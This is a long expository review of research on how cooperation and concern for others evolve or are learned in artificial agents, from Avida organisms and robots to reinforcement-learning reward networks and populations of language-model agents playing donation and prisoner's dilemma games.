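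Organisms that could donate to a parent or offspring evolved to do so nearly 100 times each. In a separate experiment without the instruction for donating to kin, selection acted against donating to random neighbors, even though neighbors were often relatives. Organisms were then allowed to donate to any neighbor whose genome was at least 85 percent similar to their own. Similarity identified carriers of the same genes more accurately than kinship did, because many offspring had two very different parents. Organisms now donated about 90 times based on similarity and fewer than 10 times based on kinship.

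Cheats can also exploit help between relatives. In 2004, Sherri Goings and colleagues used Avida to study organisms that killed themselves to kill unrelated neighbors. They described "kin-cheaters", which benefit from their relatives' sacrifices without making any. Clune and colleagues explain why such cheats don't necessarily destroy cooperation. An organism that mutates to donate less still receives help from its closest relatives, so its descendants replace them. The cheats then have only other cheats as relatives, and more generous families nearby outcompete them. This explanation is a thought experiment, but it fits the high levels of donation in the runs.

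*Suicidal selection*, a 2019 Avida study of organisms that die to help their relatives, describes how cheats also receive help when the organisms define kin too broadly. When they define it too narrowly, they exclude mutants that carry the gene for sacrifice, including those with useful new traits, and these mutants fail to spread.

Clune and colleagues also tested "green-beard" donation. Biologists call a gene a green beard if it gives its carriers a visible mark and makes them help others with the mark. In Avida, the software checked whether an organism carried the instruction for green-beard donation and had used it at least once. Green-beard donations could therefore go only to other green-beard donors, and no organism could fake the mark. Organisms rarely used this method, even though it should have been perfect, and kept donating to genetically similar neighbors.

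This was because one donation was enough to qualify. Suppose every organism donates twice, so that each loses 10 units and receives 100 on average. A mutant that donates once loses only 5 and still receives about 100, so it spreads. The researchers tested this by requiring 1, 25, 50 or 100 donations to qualify. In each case, donations rose to the required number and hardly went beyond it. Agents selected with a pass mark for cooperation should likewise evolve to cooperate just enough to pass, even if the test is perfectly accurate.

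The problem disappeared when organisms could donate only to others that had donated exactly as often as they had. An organism that donated less then lost the help of more generous ones. Donations rose close to the maximum and stayed there for thousands of generations. Donors and recipients were separated by about 53 mutations on average, compared with 14 when organisms helped parents and offspring, so organisms were helping others that had little in common with them except how often they donated.

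That is encouraging for a designer who wants cooperation among agents that aren't copies of each other. But the approach depends on reliable information about how much each agent helps. The Avida program supplied that information, whereas agents in the real world would have reason to fake it. A looser version of the idea may be more practical. *50 shades of greenbeard* (2023) models individuals that help others who resemble them in several traits, and finds that altruism persists robustly when there are many traits to compare.

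### Why reciprocity is harder to evolve

*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016) later repeated the comparison between related and unrelated partners with a different setup. It evolved 100 simulated robots for 500 generations, in ten runs that paired each robot with its own clone and ten that paired robots at random. Clones evolved to help each other often, but unrelated robots rarely helped. The researchers then made the partner invisible, so that a robot could help only by accident. Unrelated robots helped less when they could see their partner than when they couldn't, which means they had evolved to avoid helping.

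These robots had no memory, so they couldn't return help. When the researchers gave robots a memory, reciprocity still didn't evolve. To reciprocate, a robot has to help, detect whether its partner helps, and adjust what it does next. A mutation that produces only one of these abilities gives no advantage, so selection doesn't preserve it while the others appear. Reciprocity evolved only when it needed very few mutations. A designer can therefore satisfy Nowak's threshold for direct reciprocity and still not get tit-for-tat.

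Agents that learn from each other can acquire new behavior without waiting for mutations. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* (2025) reports that robots in such swarms can reduce their own chance of survival to help robots they share information with. Sharing what they have learned thus plays a role similar to genetic relatedness.

Learning within a lifetime can also find steps that mutation misses. The selfish learners studied by Geng and colleagues developed reciprocal strategies without evolving over generations, because they could try different responses to a partner many times. But the robots in the sharing experiment kept sharing partly because their 33 weights were fixed for life, so none could discover that keeping its food would earn it more. An agent that learns could discover this, and experiments with fixed networks can't show whether it would keep cooperating.

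## Deep reinforcement learning with evolved rewards

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns by trial and error. Unlike the food-sharing robots, agents trained this way usually discover when helping earns them less. A designer can still evolve the reward these agents learn from, because learning doesn't change it. DeepMind's Cleanup experiment tested whether this gives the agents a lasting reason to help.

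### Valuing what helps only indirectly

The idea of searching for a reward is older than the experiment. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, define the best reward function as

$$r^* = \arg\max_r \; \mathbb{E}\,[F(h)].$$

Here $h$ is the whole life of an agent that learns from reward $r$ in a randomly chosen environment, and $F(h)$ is its fitness. The definition doesn't require the reward to resemble the fitness.

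In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Each step on which it isn't hungry adds one to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but a thirsty agent can't eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best reward based only on eating also penalized thirst. The best penalty was 0.04 per step. With a much larger penalty, agents drank so often that they ate too little.

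The best agents' reward includes thirst directly, although their fitness measure doesn't. So selection for one thing can produce agents that value another for its own sake, at least in the sense that their reward includes it. Concern for others could evolve in the same way if helping raised the helper's fitness. Helping doesn't do this in a social dilemma, so a better search for rewards isn't enough to produce that concern there.

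*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), a second paper from Singh, Lewis and colleagues, argues that a major function of intrinsic rewards is to make up for an agent's limitations. Its example is a bird looking for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. Each time the bird eats the worm, a new one appears in a different corridor. The bird can't see the worm from a distance and wrongly expects it where it found worms before. With a reward only for eating, the bird got stuck and ate about one worm over 10,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate about 60, and one with an extra reward for doing things it hadn't done recently ate about 409. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010) also found rewards that helped agents learn better than the task's natural reward.

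Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an agent with a full understanding of the world would do best by valuing only its number of descendants. By the same reasoning, if concern for others evolves only because agents can't foresee the return from helping, agents that could foresee it would not benefit from that concern.

### Cleaning and restraint

Wang and colleagues used two games, Cleanup and Harvest, which Hughes and colleagues classify as different kinds of dilemma. Cleanup is a public goods dilemma, in which someone has to make a personal sacrifice to provide a resource that everyone shares. Harvest is a commons dilemma, in which everyone is tempted to use up a shared resource. Apples in Harvest grow back faster when there are other apples nearby, so players who pick as fast as they can soon have none left to pick.

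Both games have five players and last 1,000 steps. A fine takes 1 point from the player that imposes it and 50 from its target. Cleanup starts without apples, so players can't eat until at least one of them has cleaned.

The reward network computes

$$u = \mathbf{v}^\top \sigma(\mathbf{W}^\top \mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}).$$

The list $\mathbf{f}$ contains the five players' tallies of recent points, with the agent's own first. A player that eats an apple every ten steps has a tally of about 4. The ten weights in $\mathbf{W}$ combine the tallies into two weighted sums, and $\mathbf{b}$ adds a constant to each. The function $\sigma$ replaces negative results with zero, and the two numbers in $\mathbf{v}$ determine how much each result adds to or subtracts from the intrinsic reward $u$.

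The experiment dates from 2018, and its agents are tiny by current standards. Wang and colleagues compared the five arrangements below. Scores are the five players' combined points per game.

| Partners | Reward network | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | About 0 | About 400 |
| Random | One per agent | About 0 | Moderately above 400 |
| Similar in cooperativeness | None | About 0 | About 400 |
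| Similar in cooperativeness | One per agent | As high as with hand-written inequity aversion | As high as with hand-written inequity aversion |
| Random | One shared by all five | As high as with hand-written inequity aversion | As high as with hand-written inequity aversion |

With random partners and separate networks, evolution mostly produced selfish weights, as predicted by the model in which each agent inherits a weight $w$ on its partner's gain.

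The third row is more surprising because matching cooperators with cooperators made no difference unless the agents also had reward networks. In the donation game, helpers spread if they meet each other often enough. The results probably differ because agents in the donation game inherit their behavior, whereas the agents here keep learning. An agent may inherit a policy that cleans the river, but cleaning earns it no points, so further learning replaces cleaning with eating. A reward network that gives the agent reward for other players' apples keeps reinforcing cleaning for as long as the agent learns.

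This also means the policy network may not be safe to use without the reward network. If engineers removed the reward network after training and let the agent keep learning from apples alone, it would learn from the same signal as the populations in the first row. Wang and colleagues didn't try this.

In another version, the reward network received forecasts of each player's future points instead of tallies of recent ones. Populations with shared reward networks still did better than those without reward networks, but they were less stable and generally did worse than when the networks used tallies. This was probably because players have to learn to make good forecasts before the reward network is useful.

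### What the networks rewarded

The shared networks evolved differently in the two games. In Cleanup, one of the two numbers in $\mathbf{v}$ ended up close to zero and the weights in $\mathbf{W}$ tended to be positive, so the intrinsic reward was roughly a weighted sum of everyone's recent points. Wang and colleagues interpret this to mean that it was enough for agents to find other agents' rewards rewarding.

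The weights on the different players were arbitrary, because each game had a new random set of players and there was no benefit to weighting one place on the list more than another. The network also could not reward an agent for helping a particular player, because its input was only points, with no record of who had earned them in earlier games.

In Harvest, both numbers in $\mathbf{v}$ were large, and they had opposite signs. As an example with invented weights, let $S$ be the sum of the five tallies, and let the intrinsic reward be $S$ minus twice the amount by which $S$ exceeds 20. As the players eat faster, the reward rises until each eats an apple every ten steps, when $S$ is 20. Beyond that rate the reward falls, reaching zero when each eats an apple every five steps.

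Such a network rewards an agent when the group picks apples at a moderate rate, not when its neighbors have as many apples as possible. Wang and colleagues suggest that Harvest needed such a reward to stop others from overexploiting the apples. Players with shared networks earned very similar amounts in Harvest. In Cleanup, their earnings were less equal even when the group did well, perhaps because some players cleaned while others ate.

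The same selection environment therefore produced something like concern for others' earnings in one game and something like a conservation rule in the other. A designer who saw only the group's score couldn't have told which had evolved. In this case the network could be inspected because it has only fourteen weights, but the interpretation is still partly a guess, since several combinations of weights can produce similar rewards.

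### Group reward by another route?

A shared network spreads according to the group's combined points, so a skeptic can say that the designers might as well have skipped evolution and rewarded every player with the group's total.

The goal is the same. Once all five players share a reward network, scoring the group ranks networks in the same order as scoring them by their players' average points, because the group's total is five times that average. The important step is sharing the network, which gives the reward networks in a game a relatedness of 1 even though the policy networks are different. No reward network can get ahead by exploiting another, because all the players in a game have the same one.

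Evolution can still produce a better learning signal than the group's total reward. In Harvest, picking too fast raises the total at first and lowers it only later, when the field is bare. These agents discount future rewards by 1 percent per step, so a loss 500 steps away counts for less than 1 percent of its size. An evolved reward network can penalize fast picking immediately, which is useful even when all the players share the same goal.

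The advantage is less clear in Cleanup. Du and colleagues explain that a single reward shared by a whole team is hard to learn from because it doesn't show which player's action was responsible. A weighted sum of everyone's recent points has much the same problem. The experiment had no comparison group that received only the total, so we don't know how much the evolved networks improved on it.

The shared-network result shows that a designer who wants a group to do well can use evolution to find a reward that makes the group's members learn to cooperate. It's weak evidence that selection produces concern for others when motives can spread without the group succeeding.

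The populations matched by cooperativeness are better evidence for that. Each of their reward networks spread according to its own player's points, never the group's total. Agents that valued others' points did well because they met each other. However, the designers had to specify what cooperation looks like in each game. In Cleanup, they counted cleaning. In Harvest, they counted an agent as cooperative if it earned less than the group's average, which would also describe an agent that can't find apples. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that honest signals of cooperativeness aren't normally available.

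It's also unclear whose disposition a shared reward network represents. A policy network receives a different reward network from one game to the next, so its motives can change between games. Wang and colleagues note that this departs from the usual theory of multi-level selection, in which members stay with their group. They compare a reward network to a cultural norm, which can spread because groups that hold it do well, whatever happens to the individuals in them. On that reading, the experiment selected norms for groups whose members changed from game to game and followed whichever norm they were given.

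### What the experiment left out

Wang and colleagues scored each network only in the game where it evolved and only with partners from the same population. A network evolved in Cleanup could do harm in Harvest, because an agent rewarded for its neighbors' recent apples has no incentive to get them to harvest more slowly.

The researchers also did not introduce a selfish player. Suppose one player in a game of Cleanup learns only from its own points, while the other four use a shared network. The network would reward the four when the selfish player eats, just as it does when anyone else eats, so they could keep cleaning for it indefinitely. The guilty agents of Hughes and colleagues had a similar weakness. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) examines the harder problem of how an agent that learns only from its own reward can keep up cooperation, resist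 exploitation, and get a partner to cooperate when it would otherwise defect.

The tallies were always accurate, and they may also have given agents some information about how players they couldn't see were doing, because the policy network receives its last intrinsic reward as an input. Part of the improvement could come from agents knowing more about the group, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of caring more about it.

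### Kinship written into the reward

Research on social preferences in such games continues, for example in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026). Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, base the preference on genetic relatedness, much as Metta's kinship scores do. Each agent has a list of artificial genes. The similarity $h$ of two agents is the share of positions at which their genes match, and each agent's reward is

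$$r_i^* = r_i + \sum_{j \neq i} h_{ij}\, r_j.$$

For example, two agents with the genes 1111 and 1110 have a similarity of three quarters, so each receives its own points plus three quarters of the other's.

The paper reports two experiments, both with simple learners that play prisoner's dilemmas on a network. The first had 64 agents, one for every possible list of six two-valued genes. Agents couldn't see each other's genes, but each learned separately how to treat each opponent. They learned to cooperate with opponents whose similarity was above the ratio of cost to benefit, as in Hamilton's rule. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, an agent should help the 41 others that share at least three of its genes, refuse the 7 that share one or none, and be indifferent to the 15 that share exactly two. When agents received only their own points, they all defected.

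In the second experiment, each agent had to treat all its neighbors alike. The agents lived in eight communities of eight, with identical genes inside each community. Cooperation was more common when agents had fewer links to other communities, because more of their neighbors were then genetically identical to them. If outside links are as likely as inside ones, the average genetic similarity to a neighbor works out to about 0.49, so the benefit of helping has to be about twice the cost. If outside links are a tenth as likely, the average is about 0.75, and a benefit of 1.34 times the cost is enough.

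An agent that receives $h$ times its partner's points gains $hb - c$ by helping, so any competent learner will help when that is positive. The match with Hamilton's rule therefore shows that the agents learned what the designers rewarded, though Rosseau and colleagues present it as a sign that the approach agrees with biology. The rule was a real test for the food-sharing robots, whose genes could have evolved either way, but in these experiments nothing was born, died or passed on genes.

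For the evolutionary part of their work, Rosseau and colleagues plan to move to Neural MMO, an open-source game world where agents gather food and water and can attack each other. An agent that reproduces would give a quarter of its health and resources to its offspring, whose genes would sometimes mutate. They propose comparing three rewards.

- The longevity reward pays an agent at every step for each related type that still exists, in proportion to similarity.
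- The replication reward pays it for births of relatives and penalizes it for their deaths.
- The combined reward pays it at every step for every living relative, so two copies count twice.

The researchers expect an arms race in which the agents keep setting each other harder problems, and they hope it will produce more advanced social intelligence. They also expect alliances that don't divide neatly into teams. Suppose agents of type A share 60 percent of their genes with type B and 60 percent with type C, while B and C share only 20 percent. When resources are scarce, B and C may fight, and A may mediate between them. But A may instead join one to wipe out the other, because having one related type left is better for A than having none.

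Even in this world, selection couldn't create or remove the concern for relatives. Mutation would change which agents count as relatives, but the formula that makes relatives valuable would be the same for every agent.

Favoritism toward relatives can also evolve without such a formula. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024), agents evolve continuously in a simulated ecology, with no fixed generations. Kin selection of feeding emerged even though the only special provision for kinship was that agents could tell apart adults, infants and their own offspring.

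### Social motives without a group score

Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, let social motives evolve without scoring groups or matching agents by cooperativeness. Their prey gain energy from food, lose it by moving, and die if it runs out. Prey with more energy are more likely to reproduce. Each newborn inherits four reward weights, with random changes, and learns all its behavior from scratch. One weight sets how rewarding it is to be close to other prey. It can be positive or negative and starts near zero.

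In the standard environment, this social weight became positive in most of the five runs, each lasting almost 500 generations of prey. In two runs, prey evolved a strong attraction to each other and, oddly, an attraction of varying strength to predators. In another run, the population split into a lineage that stayed in groups and a more solitary one that turned away from predators more sharply. The solitary lineage eventually became the larger one.

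The environment also affected the social weight. Prey evolved to like company more when predators had larger mouths and could catch them more easily. When food was scarcer, more prey evolved to dislike company. When dangerous pits replaced predators, the weight was consistently negative in the five runs that didn't end in extinction.

The reward depends on how near another animal is and would be the same if that animal were starving, so these animals don't value each other's welfare. Being in a group probably protects prey from predators, so the motive to stay close evolves where protection outweighs the extra competition for food. Unlike a shared reward network, this motive had to benefit the individual that carried it.

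Runs with identical rules but different random starting points ended with different social motives, so a designer who ran the simulation only once could easily have mistaken an accident for a reliable effect. Wang and colleagues' error bars show variation among the agents in a population, not among repeated runs, so they don't indicate how often evolution would produce the same reward network.

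## Agents shaped by the partners they learn with

A designer can also leave agents selfish and choose the partners they learn with. These agents inherit no concern for others, and no outer loop selects which of them are copied. If they learn to cooperate, it is because of how their partners respond to them.

### How agents create problems for each other

Softmax's game worlds are meant to produce a social autocurriculum, in which agents keep setting each other new challenges as they adapt. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) defines a challenge as a change in how well one way of acting works compared with others. In the board game Go, a player who is alone and wants to surround as much of the board as possible with black stones can place them along the edge, and then has nothing left to learn. Once an opponent places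 white stones, each player's best move depends on the other's, and people have been studying the game for thousands of years.

*Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) describes an experiment that shows one cycle in a social dilemma. The researchers trained selfish learners on a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators got 3 each, two defectors got 1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator got 4 while the cooperator got 0. Before each round, every agent picked a partner, knowing only what each of the others had done in its last game. The chosen agent couldn't refuse.

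When the program paired agents at random, they quickly learned to defect and never stopped. When they could choose their partners, they went through four phases, which the researchers identified from 14 runs.

| Training episodes (approximate) | What agents learn | What this changes |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,500 | To defect, because they can't yet choose partners well | Most games pay only 1, so a cooperative partner is worth finding |
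| 2,500 to 5,000 | To pick recent cooperators and exploit them | Cooperators play more games, but need a defense |
| 5,000 to 15,000 | To retaliate against defectors and cooperate with cooperators | Defectors find fewer agents to exploit |
| After 15,000 | Mostly to play tit-for-tat | Little, so the population settles |

By episode 10,000, about 90 percent of the agents chosen as partners had cooperated in their last game. The agents still learned only from their own points, but cooperation had become a way to attract partners and avoid retaliation.

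However, retaliation made an agent less likely to be chosen as a partner. Others could see only its last action, so an agent that had just punished a defector looked like a defector itself. In the third phase, agents that always cooperated earned the most. They avoided this penalty, while tit-for-tat players kept the defectors in check. If every agent had copied the unconditional cooperators and stopped retaliating, defection would have become profitable again. Leibo and colleagues argue that solving one social dilemma generally creates another, over who will enforce the solution.

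An autocurriculum can therefore cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, without agents learning anything new. It can also end, as it did here, where agents that remembered one action had only four strategies to choose from.

The result also depends on how often agents explore by acting at random. More exploration moved the population through the phases faster but left it less cooperative. With too little exploration, the population never reached cooperation, even in twice as many episodes. The payoffs may matter too. An exploited cooperator got 0, so being picked by a defector was no worse than not being picked. In the donation game, a cooperator would lose a point each time a defector exploited it, so being picked often could be ruinous in the second phase.

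*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) studies partner choice combined with punishment. Agents choose partners by reputation and then play ten rounds with them, so a bad choice matters for longer.

### Random stakes in each other's rewards

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, gave agents temporary stakes in each other's success. For each training episode, the program sorted the agents into new random groups and gave each agent a weighted average of its group's rewards, with new weights each time. Agents saw only a noisy reading of the weights and a measure of how noisy it was. The noise differed between agents, so one agent could know that it shared rewards with another while the other had little idea.

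The main game was a repeated donation game in which helping takes 2 from the helper and gives the partner 4. If an agent puts a weight of 0.6 on its own reward and 0.4 on its partner's, helping is worth $-0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 4 = 0.4$ to it, so it helps even if it gets nothing back. Within a group, if one agent has a stake in another's reward, the other also has a stake in its reward. A partner that can't see its own weights can therefore take the help as a sign that the two share rewards, and help in return. An agent that gets no help has reason to stop helping. Agents thus learn to respond to what others do because they are uncertain who shares their rewards.

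Baker then ran tests in which the agents had no stake in each other and were told so. Agents trained without stakes defected throughout. Those trained with uncertain stakes cooperated with each other, and they defected more often against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated. They probably cooperated because a selfish agent that knows it has no stake still can't tell how much its partner knows. If the partner may be following its lead, helping is in the agent's own interest.

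Two variations support this account. When both agents received the same noisy readings, they learned to defect. When their readings differed but were equally noisy, they learned to cooperate, but often kept helping a partner that always defected. Agents resisted exploitation best when they had trained with partners that might know more or less than they did.

Reputation was harder to learn. In a three-agent version, one agent watched the other two play, then played one of them for the first time in the last round. It usually treated that player as the player had treated others. When an agent had to tell a reliable partner from a defector over a longer period, it cooperated up to 60 percent more with the reliable one in some runs, but was far from perfect.

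The agents also formed teams. In one game, each of five agents chose another agent or nobody. If two agents chose each other, each received a reward of 2. If an agent's choice was not returned, it lost 2 and the agent it chose gained 1. Selfish learners formed no pairs and earned nothing, while agents trained with random stakes formed pairs that usually lasted the whole episode.

In a more complicated world called Oasis, three agents needed food but there was only enough for two. After training with random stakes, average reward rose and deaths fell, but up to 90 percent of the deaths in an episode were of the same agent. The other two had joined forces to keep it away from the food, so average reward alone would have been a misleading measure of cooperation among all three.

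Random stakes also produced cooperation in Cleanup and Harvest, where the uncertainty made no difference. Baker doesn't present the method as a complete solution. It took millions of episodes in Oasis, and the experiments involved only small groups.

### Exploiting a partner that learns

Another line of work keeps rewards unchanged and relies on agents noticing how their partners learn. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) mixes two kinds of selfish agents in a donation game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2. Naive learners consider only the current game and adjust their behavior between games. Learning-aware agents see a long series of games, so they can learn how their actions change what a partner does later.

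A learning-aware agent can extort a naive one. Suppose it returns its partner's help three times in four and never helps after a refusal. A partner that always refuses ends up with nothing, while one that always helps gives up 1 per round and gets back 1.5 on average. A naive learner learns to help because helping earns it 0.5 per round. The extorting agent earns 1.25 per round, more than the 1 it would earn if both always helped.

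Suppose two agents extort each other. Each sometimes fails to return help, the other then refuses to help, and soon neither is helping. But each usually returns the other's help, so each can earn more by helping more often. As both learn this, their extortion turns into cooperation. Neither can safely help unconditionally, because the other would learn to exploit it.

Vulnerability to exploitation can lead to cooperation because an agent that adapts to its partner can be pushed into helping, and when both adapt, each pushes the other. Meulemans and colleagues found that learning-aware agents extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other, although nobody told them which kind they were facing. When the group had no naive learners, the learning-aware agents all defected. Without partners that visibly learned from one game to the next, they couldn't discover that their own behavior could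 change a partner's.

The same pattern appeared in a two-player version of Cleanup, in which players can temporarily freeze each other. Learning-aware agents got naive partners to do more of the cleaning and to freeze them less often. The naive partners still earned more than they did with agents trained by earlier methods. When both players were learning-aware, they divided the cleaning more fairly.

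*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) gets the same effect without separating the agents into two kinds. Its agents are small neural networks that remember the whole 100-round game. They play half their games against each other and half against simple programs. Each program has five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round. Agents don't know who they are playing, so to do well they have to work out what kind of partner they have from its moves and adjust during the game. Researchers call this in-context learning, meaning that the behavior changes while the network's weights stay fixed.

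Weis and colleagues tested the explanation in stages.

1. They trained an agent only against the simple programs. It learned to identify each one and play the best response within a game.
2. They froze that agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it. Under one of two training methods, it earned about 1.25, where full cooperation would give 1.
3. They trained two extorting agents together, and both became more cooperative, within each game and over the course of training. Under the method that had produced the stronger extortion, however, some pairs later fell back into defection.

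Agents trained with the full mixture of partners learned to cooperate with each other under both methods. Agents defected when the researchers told them what type of partner they had. An agent that already knows its partner's type doesn't need to infer that type from the partner's moves, so the partner can't influence the agent by behaving differently. Agents that trained only with another learner also defected, because they never had to adapt to different partners.

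These results come from a two-player game with two possible actions. Weis and colleagues suggest that the approach could scale to large language models, which already learn in context and train on varied behavior, but the experiment doesn't test this.

The cooperation is also conditional by construction. Each agent maximizes its own points and helps because its partner would respond badly if it didn't. When the agents recognized a program that didn't reciprocate, they mostly defected. Against a partner that always helps, an agent does best by defecting every round, earning 2 points instead of 1. So the partners that agents like these treat worst include the most generous ones and any that can't retaliate. An agent that inherited a large enough weight on its partner's gain would help in both cases.

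### Testing with strangers

Agents that cooperate with their training partners may simply have learned those partners' habits. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a standard test for this, with more than 80 scenarios. Developers can train agents in a game for as long as they like. Testers then put the agents, no longer allowed to learn, into the same game with a "background population" they have never met.

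In resident mode, the agents under test are the majority, and the test is whether they keep cooperating when a few strangers join them. In visitor mode, they are the minority and may have to follow unfamiliar conventions. A third mode fills the game with copies of a single agent to see what happens if everyone behaves as it does. A population of Cleanup agents in which some only clean and others only eat would fail this third test, because copies of a cleaner never eat and copies of an eater soon run out of food. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) still separates training partners from test partners, and warns that agents overfitted to familiar partners can be extremely brittle.

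In the 2021 results, agents trained to maximize everyone's combined reward often coped less well with strangers than agents trained to maximize their own reward, which complicates efforts to produce cooperation by rewarding the group. One likely reason for the difference is that agents with a common reward have no incentive to exploit each other, so they get little practice in dealing with exploitation. Baker gives this as an argument against training agents only with cooperative partners.

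However, Melting Pot's main score is the average reward of the agents under test and excludes the strangers' rewards. An agent can raise it by cooperating well or by taking advantage of generous strangers. The selfishly trained agents' better scores therefore don't show that they were better partners. Leibo and colleagues suggest also measuring how the background population fares, which a designer interested in ethical dispositions would need to know.

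The 2024 Concordia contest applied the same idea to language-model agents. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* that 25 teams submitted agents. All the agents used Gemma 2, a small model with nine billion parameters, and teams could change only the code around the model, such as its memory and instructions. The agents haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, organized a strike, negotiated an alliance between villages and played social dilemmas on a reality show. For the final evaluation, the organizers used 14 new scenarios with unfamiliar characters.

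In most scenarios, an agent could do well only by finding opportunities for mutual gain, so the score measures cooperation better than Melting Pot's does. The scenarios also included some uncooperative characters to test whether agents would adapt. The average score was 0.426, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Only five agents did significantly better than a simple "rational agent" that the organizers used for comparison.

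When a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behavior, each of these requirements lowered the average agent's expected score by ten to twenty percentage points. The top agents differed from the rational agent mainly in their skill at persuasion, while the weakest agents were especially poor at discouraging antisocial behavior. Common failures included making selfish decisions and losing track of the goal. Smith and colleagues often attribute these failures to the limits of the underlying model.

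Agents that another language model rated higher on traits such as fairness and empathy also tended to score higher. This is weak evidence that those traits caused their success, because most of the scenarios rewarded cooperation and the rater judged the agents from records of the same games. Persuasion is useful to an agent that wants to exploit others, so we can infer little about an agent's motives from its persuasiveness.

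The contest used a single small model from 2024, so its scores don't show much about what current models can do. Its evidence of overfitting is more relevant to selection. Several teams reported that their agents scored much higher in the development scenarios, where the teams could see results and revise their code, than in the final evaluation. These revisions acted as an outer loop of selection, which seems to have favored agents suited to the development scenarios.

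## Populations of language models under selection

The Concordia teams kept the language model fixed and revised the text and code around it. Other researchers have automated this kind of revision. They let a population of language-model agents play a game, then replace the low scorers with agents modeled on the high scorers. These agents can talk, plan and explain their choices, so they are much closer than robots or Cleanup players to the agents the proposals describe.

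### Text as the inherited part

A language model's behavior depends on its weights, which are set during training, and on its prompt, the text it receives. In most of these experiments, the weights stay fixed and each agent inherits a piece of text, such as a strategy, a personality description or an instruction to be selfish. A mutation changes the wording of that text, and the model often writes the new wording itself.

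A model trained on human writing can already play an altruist, a cheat or a tit-for-tat player, depending on the prompt. Selecting among prompts shows which of these characters does best in a given environment, but it can't produce a character the model couldn't already play. The food-sharing robots started with random weights, so their results depended on the environment and a simple network. But the same environment can give opposite results for two language models because their makers trained them differently. The selected disposition is also lost if someone replaces the prompt.

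Reiji Suzuki and Takaya Arita's *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior using a large language model* (2024) is an early example. Each agent's gene was a short description of a personality, which a language model turned into a strategy for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents with higher average payoffs left more copies, and the model mutated some descriptions to be slightly more cooperative or more selfish. Cooperative personalities evolved, but selfish ones kept invading, and the population went back and forth between the two.

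### Reputation in the donor game

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) uses a reputation-based donation game. Twelve agents start with 10 units each and alternate between giving and receiving for twelve rounds. A donor can give away any part of what it has, and the recipient gets double that amount. No two agents meet twice, so a donor can't expect its partner to return the favor. But the donor does learn what share the recipient gave away in the previous round, what that recipient's partner had given the round before, and so on up to three steps back. Agents finish with an average of 30,720 units if everyone always gives everything, and with 10 if nobody gives.

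Vallinder and Hughes ran five populations for each of three models, each for ten generations. Between generations, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores before writing their own strategies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations became richer on average, which means they gave more. Gemini 1.5 Flash populations improved little, and all five GPT-4o populations declined. One Claude strategy from the first generation started by giving 40 percent, and one from the tenth started by giving 62 percent. For GPT-4o, the figures were 20 and 6 percent.

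Even Claude developed cooperation in only three of five runs. The first generation gave 50, 53 and 54 percent on average in those three runs, and 44 and 47 percent in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population below some level of initial generosity will end in defection. That may be right, but even if initial generosity made no difference, there would be a one in ten chance that the three successful runs were the three that started out most generous.

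It's also unclear how much of the change came from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. When a model writes the mutations, the population can drift toward whatever that model tends to write, even if survival doesn't depend on the score. Repeating the experiment with randomly chosen survivors would measure this drift.

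Reputation seemed to matter, since cooperation among Claude agents grew less when donors could see only the recipient's last donation. In another version, donors could spend some of their own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Gemini agents did this in 14 percent of encounters and became much poorer. Claude agents did it in only 0.06 percent and on average became richer than without the option.

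*Agent Alignment in Evolving Social Norms* (2024) selects directly for conformity. Agents that fit the current social norms are more likely to survive and multiply. Over time, the agents fitted the changing norms better and remained good at general tasks. This is close to selecting for the human capacity to absorb norms that Stich describes, so the agents' values can only be as good as the norms they are selected to fit.

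### Models competing for places

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025), the inherited unit is a whole model, so selection could change how many copies of a model there were but not how it played. Most of the tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of an OpenAI model, a Google model and ten standard strategies such as tit-for-tat. After each of five phases, the number of copies of each model or strategy changed in proportion to the square of its score relative to the average.

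The game was the prisoner's dilemma that separated the Kantian from the altruist. Players score 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator 0. After each round, the match had a fixed chance of ending, and the models knew that chance. Against a partner that never forgives a defection, cooperating is the better choice only if the chance of another round is at least one half. The first two tournaments in the table meet that condition, but the third doesn't.

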